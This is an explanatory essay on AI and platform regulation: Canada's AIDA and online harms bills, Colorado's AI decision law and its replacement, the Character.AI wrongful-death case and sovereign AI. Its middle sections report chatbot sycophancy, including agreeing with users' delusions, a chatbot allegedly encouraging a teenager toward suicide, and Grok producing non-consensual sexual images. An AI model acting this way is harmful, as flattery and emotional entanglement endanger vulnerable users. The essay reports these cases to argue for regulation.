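The government was also preparing amendments. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, had written to the committee about them on 3 October, but witnesses still had no text for the AIDA changes. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said the minister's handling of the amendments "broke the hearings" because experts were commenting on a bill that the government intended to rewrite. Champagne had at least begun to list high-impact uses, as CIPPIC had asked, but Geist was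 puzzled to find search engines and social media algorithms listed alongside health care and law enforcement. He said he knew of no other country that treated them alike. The wording was available by 12 December, when *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) set out the changes for a law firm's readers, but Krishnamurthy had already testified by then.

Turnbull asked Krishnamurthy what would happen if Bill C-27 failed. Krishnamurthy agreed that the bill improved on existing law but doubted that Canada should "settle for a C+ bill". He said Parliament rarely had time for such legislation, so it should do its best with this chance. McPhail went further and wanted the government to start again on AIDA.

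### How the bill ended

In mid-2024 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was still working through Bill C-27 clause by clause. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, ending all unfinished government bills. Canada therefore got neither the C+ bill nor a better one. The critics were right about serious defects, and it would be unfair to blame them for this outcome, but Turnbull's question deserved a fuller answer because even a weak AIDA would have given a later Parliament something to amend.

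No single law has replaced AIDA. In June 2026 the government, now led by Mark Carney, published a new AI strategy and introduced separate bills on online safety and privacy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The online safety bill, C-34, would put duties on the companies behind AI chatbots, but these would not help someone rejected by a hiring algorithm, the kind of problem AIDA was meant to address.

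### From removing posts to regulating systems

The duties in Bill C-34 come from a long-running debate about social media that Krishnamurthy had joined before he moved to Ottawa. In 2018 he and the law professor Anupam Chander published *The Myth of Platform Neutrality*. A platform with more posts than anyone can read has to choose what order to show them in, and even the simplest order, newest first, favours people who post often. If no platform can be neutral, a law requiring neutrality is of little use, and legislators have to decide instead which effects of a platform's choices they want it to prevent.

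Canada's government first focused on individual posts. In 2021 it proposed that platforms deal within 24 hours with posts that users flagged as illegal in one of five categories, including hate speech and terrorist content. Krishnamurthy and Yuan Stevens responded with a submission titled *Overhauling the Online Harms Proposal in Canada: A Human Rights Approach*.

Suppose someone posts a video of a violent arrest with an angry caption, and another user flags it as hate speech. A moderator with a 24-hour deadline may not know the context or the local language. If the platform risks a penalty for leaving up illegal material but not for removing lawful material, it will usually delete the video. Across millions of posts, much legitimate speech would disappear, and people could silence opponents by flagging their posts.

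A duty on the platform's systems instead requires the company to find out how its service exposes people to harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. It might stop recommending violent videos to users who have not looked for them, make its complaints process easier to use, or let people appeal removals. A regulator judges whether those measures are adequate, and one bad post does not by itself put the company in breach. This is close to human rights due diligence, except that a public body can enforce it.

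It also has disadvantages. "Adequate" is a vague standard, and a cautious company might still meet it by deleting too much. A better recommendation system also does little for a woman whose former partner has just posted intimate pictures of her, because she needs them taken down that day. The Online Harms Act, which the government introduced as Bill C-63 in February 2024, therefore combined the two approaches. It gave social media companies a general duty to act responsibly and kept a 24-hour removal rule for intimate images shared without consent and content that sexually victimises children.

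Between the two proposals, the government consulted an expert panel, to which Krishnamurthy was appointed in 2022. Canadian Heritage, the department responsible, held nine workshops with the panel that year, according to the Government of Canada (2026). Bill C-63 died in the same prorogation as AIDA. Krishnamurthy has since written a chapter, "Legislating the Duty to Act Responsibly: Some Open Questions", for a collection on Canadian platform governance edited by Taylor Owen and Heidi Tworek and due in 2026.

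It remains unclear whether such duties work. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children, among other safety duties. Its regulator, Ofcom, found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect, as the chair of a House of Lords inquiry noted in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Nine months is a short time for companies to redesign their products, and exposure might have risen without the law. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect quick results in Canada.

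### The 2026 panel and AI chatbots

On 26 February 2026 the government wrote to the panel's 12 members to ask for their advice again. Krishnamurthy's second appointment was to this panel. Patriquin (2026) reported that officials were considering age limits for social media and measures against the "emerging risks" of AI chatbots. The official announcement in March mentioned only new and emerging issues. But the panel's work clearly included chatbots, since Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had said he would let the experts advise whether the new bill should cover them.

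The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* uses two recent cases to argue that Canada should regulate chatbots under its online harms law. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems repeatedly flagged a user's ChatGPT conversations. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, and months later the user carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. In each case an American company made the safety decisions alone, and no Canadian regulator had the power to examine them.

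Taylor Owen, the centre's founding director, was also on the panel and supported covering chatbots. Lianna McDonald of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection agreed, saying it would be "short-sighted" to leave them out. CKOM reported that the members were more divided about age limits.

Chatbots strengthen the case for regulating systems. When a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, there is no public post for a regulator to order taken down, and the conversation may be over before anyone complains. The law has to address how the company designed and tested the product, and what the company does when a user seems to be in danger. That last part is hard to reconcile with privacy, because a company that is expected to warn the police about a possible attack has to monitor private conversations, and most of the people it flags will probably never hurt anyone.

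The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful output, and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Social media platforms without sufficient safeguards would have to keep out children under 16, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *QuickQuotes* (2026). This rule gives companies a reason to make their services safer, though its effect depends on which safeguards count as sufficient.

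Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, quotes two advocates who welcomed the bill but thought it incomplete. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on details still to be worked out. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted more done about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A crisis protocol may miss a chatbot that agrees with someone's delusions for weeks before any crisis is visible.

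Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, which at least gives the job to a separate body instead of an official in the minister's department. The government also has to justify any limits the bill places on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in Parliament on 19 October, lists freedom of expression, protection against unreasonable searches and equality among the rights involved. Three days later, Miller said he shared concerns about how long the regulator would take to set up but could not give a date, according to CP24's *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator* (2026).

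## Colorado's AI law, chatbot speech and national control of AI

In May 2024, while AIDA was still before a parliamentary committee in Canada, Colorado enacted a law aimed at some of the same problems. The governor appointed Krishnamurthy to a task force on revising it. The legislature has since replaced the law, before any company had to comply with it.

### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado AI Act, formally the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), listed the decisions it covered, whereas AIDA had left its scope to later regulations. The list was education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made one of these decisions or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning its output helped someone decide and could change the result. Bail,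 sentencing and parole were not on the list, so the Act would probably not have covered risk scores such as COMPAS.

If a large property company bought software to score rental applications, the software's maker would be a developer under the Act and the property company a deployer. Both would have to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful unequal treatment or impact resulting from the use of AI. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, means the care a sensible company would have taken, so a company could meet it and still sell a product that turned out to discriminate. A company that followed the Act's specific requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

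The software's maker would have had to tell the property company what kinds of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for discrimination and what the system's known limits were. If the maker discovered that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its known customers. The property company needed a risk management programme, which could follow a recognised standard such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the company had done about that risk.

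Applicants would have learned before the decision that the company was using AI. Anyone it rejected would have been entitled to the main reasons, including how much the software contributed and where its data came from, and to a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. But rejected applicants could not have sued under the Act, because only the attorney general could enforce it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains.

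These duties closely resembled the human rights due diligence that Krishnamurthy and his co-authors had recommended in 2018, but with a public enforcer. They were narrower, since they dealt with discrimination and left most questions of privacy and free expression to other laws. The legislature defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, which left existing discrimination law to determine which measure of fairness counts.

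### The task force

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. In an open letter, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Polis appointed Krishnamurthy to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force for 2024–25. Its 26 members included legislators, company executives and consumer advocates, and it met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

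In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force found apparent consensus on only a handful of fairly minor changes. Its members thought that, with more time, the two sides could agree on a more precise definition of the covered decisions, on exemptions, on what developers must tell deployers and on when impact assessments are due. The report does not record who held which opinion, so it is not evidence of what Krishnamurthy himself wanted.

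Members firmly disagreed on much of what would determine the law's strength, including the meaning of "substantial factor", the right to appeal and the protection of trade secrets. They could not agree on whether to keep the duty of care at all, or whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the attorney general acted. They were also divided over an exemption that freed deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some requirements. The dispute over the duty of care also affected the definition of algorithmic discrimination, because a company's willingness to accept a broad definition depends on what it must do about such discrimination.

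The Colorado Sun (2024) reported the arguments at the task force's October meeting. Local founders were the most worried. Liz Giorgi, whose company Soona makes product pictures for online shops, wanted to know whether using AI to enhance a photograph of a medical device counted as a health care service. Three lawyers had each given her a different answer. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai, a task force member, said his company supplied tools that customers used to build their own AI, and that it could not afford to find out everything those customers did.

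The text of the Act answers both of them fairly well. A photograph of a medical device does not determine whether anyone gets health care, and a developer's duty of care extended only to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another member, complained that the founders kept objecting to things the law did not require. He said that without advance disclosure "you might as well not do regulation at all". Still, three conflicting legal opinions are a real burden for a company of 110 people with no lawyer on staff, even if two of them were wrong.

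The largest companies were less worried. IBM supported the law, and Microsoft called its general approach a reasonable start but feared that the duty to report likely discrimination would flood the attorney general's office with unnecessary notices. Seth Sternberg, a task force member who runs a home-care company, said this was because big firms already had large compliance staffs and could handle the law.

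### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

The legislature tried to amend the Act in spring 2025. In Weiser (2025), *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, the attorney general, who would have to enforce the law, asked for a one-year delay if senators could not fix it. He wanted only developers to carry out impact assessments, with an exemption for start-ups, because many deployers were ordinary organisations unprepared for the task. A small clinic, for example, would struggle to run statistical tests on software it has bought. But a developer cannot see how its product treats a particular customer's applicants unless the customer shares the results, so moving the whole duty to developers would have left some discrimination unexamined.

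The amendments failed. A special session in August only delayed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed the delay on 28 August, according to Government Technology. Krishnamurthy had served on the first task force that Polis convened. Polis's second task force then negotiated a replacement law with technology companies, business groups, and labour and progressive organisations, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

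Elon Musk's company xAI meanwhile challenged the 2024 Act in federal court on constitutional grounds. On 27 April 2026 the court blocked enforcement while the case continued. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the order a temporary restraining order, but Enterprise DNA, a business website, calls it a stay by a magistrate judge. Enterprise DNA also says the US Justice Department later joined xAI's side. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws had complicated matters.

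Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law covers most of the same decisions but drops legal services. It applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a decision, which excludes trivial and clerical uses.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
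| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No general duty of care |
| Checking the system | Impact assessment every year and after substantial changes | No impact assessment; companies keep records for three years |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
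| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The replacement is stronger than its predecessor in one respect, because it spells out what human review requires. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. But a company only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that uses a ranking tool to help reject 5,000 applicants will probably say that it isn't commercially reasonable to review each of them.

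In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. The 2018 report's example of the borrower and the ten lenders supports this criticism. Under the 2024 Act, each lender would have had to check its system for discrimination every year. Under the replacement, the borrower learns more about one refusal, which is useful if the lender had the wrong income on file, but nobody has to examine the other applications. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the lender, but someone has to find evidence of discrimination first.

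As of early December 2026, the duties in Colorado's AI decision law have not taken effect. They start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, a possibility raised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January as the deadline.

The attorney general's department published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the attorney general later. That is a fair point, but the legislature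 had by then given companies two and a half years' warning that some law of this kind was coming.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The draft rules also implement a second 2026 Colorado statute, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act, which deals with chatbots. The First Amendment's protection of free speech partly determines how far any American state can regulate what a chatbot produces. Krishnamurthy's clinic addressed that question in March 2025, in a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

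Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself in 2024 after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the product's defective design led to his death.

The company asked the judge to dismiss the case before any fact-finding. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, its motion relied on earlier cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate Character.AI users' right to receive the chatbots' output. This second argument can succeed even if a machine has no rights of its own.

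Student attorneys supervised by Krishnamurthy drafted the clinic's brief for three youth organisations, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Grigic, one of the students, summarises it in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The brief argues that a language model's output is not speech because the model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It draws a comparison with copyright, which does not protect works that no human created. It also argues that the court needed evidence before it could decide any First Amendment question. The clients put the argument about evidence first. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression* (2025) calls the status of chatbot output "a novel and untested legal question" and says the court should learn how the technology works and who controls it before ruling.

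The request for evidence is by far the safest of these arguments. The copyright comparison is less persuasive, because copyright decides who owns a work, while free speech law also protects the people who want to read it. It is also not obvious that chatbot output lacks human intent. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in its own brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that this output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users. EFF warned that if the output had no protection, governments could ban chatbots that criticise them. This objection is especially awkward for a human rights lawyer, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. A court could avoid the danger EFF describes by treating a government ban on certain opinions differently from a claim that a company was careless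 in designing a product for children.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Courthouse News quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", though its report overstates this as saying that language models are not speech. According to the Free Speech Center, she added "at this stage" and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output. The clinic's clients therefore got the fact-finding they had asked for, and the court left open whether the output is protected speech.

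Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output is still an open question. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies settled several similar suits in principle at the same time. No appeal court ruled on Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), TechFreedom urges them to do so, arguing that a government that could control AI output could control how people understand the past and present.

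### Data, borders and the right of transit

Character.AI's maker and its young user were both in the United States. When a chatbot's maker and user are in different countries, somebody has to decide whose law applies, and Krishnamurthy has worked on versions of that problem for a decade. His 2016 paper *Cloudy with a Conflict of Laws* concerns the treaties under which police in one country ask another country's government for evidence. Cloud companies may store one suspect's emails in several countries, which makes it hard to know which government to ask. In 2017 he and three co-authors studied whether a court can order a company to remove online content everywhere or only for users in the court's own country.

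His later articles question the assumption, common to such disputes, that the internet is subject to ordinary territorial sovereignty. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, observes that most accounts have taken this view for 25 years because nearly all of the internet's cables, servers and users are on some state's territory. He replies that people experience cyberspace as a distinct place, and that international law has too few safeguards against states splitting the internet into national networks. Territorial sovereignty is also hard to reconcile with democracies' promises to keep the internet open and global.

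He had been lecturing since 2021 on what internet law could learn from the law of the sea, where a state's authority weakens with distance from its coast. A coastal state has nearly full control of its ports, but it must let foreign ships pass peacefully through the waters just off its coast. Further out, its powers mostly concern resources such as fish and oil.

In *The Internet and the Lost Law of Transit*, Krishnamurthy (2026) proposes extending the protections of transit law to the internet. For centuries, states have had to let foreign people and goods cross their territory on certain journeys that begin and end elsewhere. He considers this a right of the traveller rather than a favour from the state, and traces it to the responsibilities that come with hosting infrastructure the whole world uses. No such rule protects internet traffic. He attributes this gap to a historical accident.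 He derives six core principles from four centuries of transit law and finds similar ones in domestic rules for networks and utilities. The Berkman Klein Center compares his proposal to the rules for ships in international straits such as the Strait of Hormuz.

Under a transit rule, Egypt could not block or tamper with a message from Kenya to Germany merely because the cable carrying it crosses Egyptian soil. The rule would not help Egyptians whose own government cut off their connection, because their traffic begins or ends in Egypt. The right to free expression is more useful to them.

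A coastal state can also see a tanker and often knows what it carries, but a state cannot easily tell whether an encrypted data stream is a video call or part of a cyberattack. States will therefore want a security exception, and a broad one would defeat the rule. The right of passage for ships, on which the proposal is modeled, is itself disputed. When Iran signed the 1982 convention on the law of the sea, it declared that only states that joined the convention could claim its right of passage through straits. Krishnamurthy's proposal would need states to accept a new obligation when, by his own account, they are growing bolder in interfering with digital infrastructure.

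### Sovereign AI

A right of transit would protect the connection between a hospital in Nairobi and an AI model in California from interference by the countries in between, but it would not stop the United States from ordering the model's owner to shut off the service. That risk is one reason for the spread of sovereign AI, a state's effort to have AI models, computing or data under its own control. By January 2026 there were nearly 130 such national initiatives in more than 50 countries, according to figures from the think tank CNAS cited by Lawfare.

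Krishnamurthy's article on national control of AI, "The Sovereign AI Myth", is forthcoming in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*. He presented it at the Wharton School and Cornell Tech in early 2026, after giving talks in autumn 2025 under the milder title "The Trouble with AI Sovereignty". Both titles suggest he is sceptical of the idea. His interest in the companies behind AI products dates back to at least 2024, when he spoke on "The AI Supply Chain" at Emory University.

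Other researchers have explained why complete independence is hard to achieve. A country may own a data centre, staff it with its own citizens and write the rules for its use, yet still depend on American chips, models and cloud software. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration's offer to help other countries build "sovereign" AI with American technology. The buyer controls the system's day-to-day behaviour, but the United States may still control whether it can be repaired, expanded or replaced. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) accept in *Is AI sovereignty possible* that sovereign AI can benefit national security, but their full report for Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data AI depends on.

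In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on AI licensing. This made the case for sovereign AI much stronger, because governments elsewhere saw that Washington could, without consulting them, take away a tool their agencies and companies relied on. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the main international reaction as concern about an American "kill switch". NDTV published an opinion article titled *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*.

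Human rights law can also support national control of AI, since the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes health care among its rights. If a country's hospitals use a foreign model to triage patients, another government can interrupt that care overnight, and patients have no obvious court to turn to. The Tumbler Ridge and Grok cases in Canada also suggest that a government that controls none of the technology may be unable to protect people from it.

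Much of this argument holds even if full independence is impossible. A country does not have to make its own chips to keep the hospital's model working. It could run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on domestic computers. A later order from abroad could stop updates but could not delete the copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers stop choosing between complete sovereignty and complete openness and instead discuss "partial sovereignty", which is how countries already build AI. Calling sovereignty a "myth" is fair for nearly every state if the word means self-sufficiency, but too strong if it means only surviving a cut-off for a few months.

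For a human rights lawyer, the more serious objection is that governments can misuse their control of AI. A state that owns the country's main chatbot can suppress criticism in its answers, and one that holds the records can search them. A privacy law alone may not prevent this, as the Canadian police's use of Clearview showed. Without an independent regulator, a sovereign system might leave citizens more exposed to their own government, even if it frees them from a foreign company.

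International law offers little protection to states that do build their own systems. According to Lawfare, the usual tests for a violation of sovereignty in cyberspace are whether an operation causes harmful effects or involves coercion. A foreign intelligence service that secretly copied a national model without damaging anything might meet neither test.

The principle behind the transit article suggests a different remedy for dependence. If a state that hosts infrastructure used worldwide owes duties to those who rely on it, a state that hosts the leading AI models could be required to give foreign users notice and reasons before cutting them off. The United States would be unlikely to accept this, especially for models that could help with cyberattacks, and it has most of the bargaining power.

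Krishnamurthy has doubts about sovereign AI, but he is not hostile to what these states want. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he plans to study how ideas of government from before the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 might accommodate the demand for digital sovereignty. Historians conventionally date the system of territorial states to that peace. In medieval Europe, a person could owe obedience to a king, a bishop and a guild at once, each in different matters. An AI service could similarly answer to one country for its security and to another for its treatment of patients there, although medieval authorities constantly fought over the boundaries between their jurisdictions.
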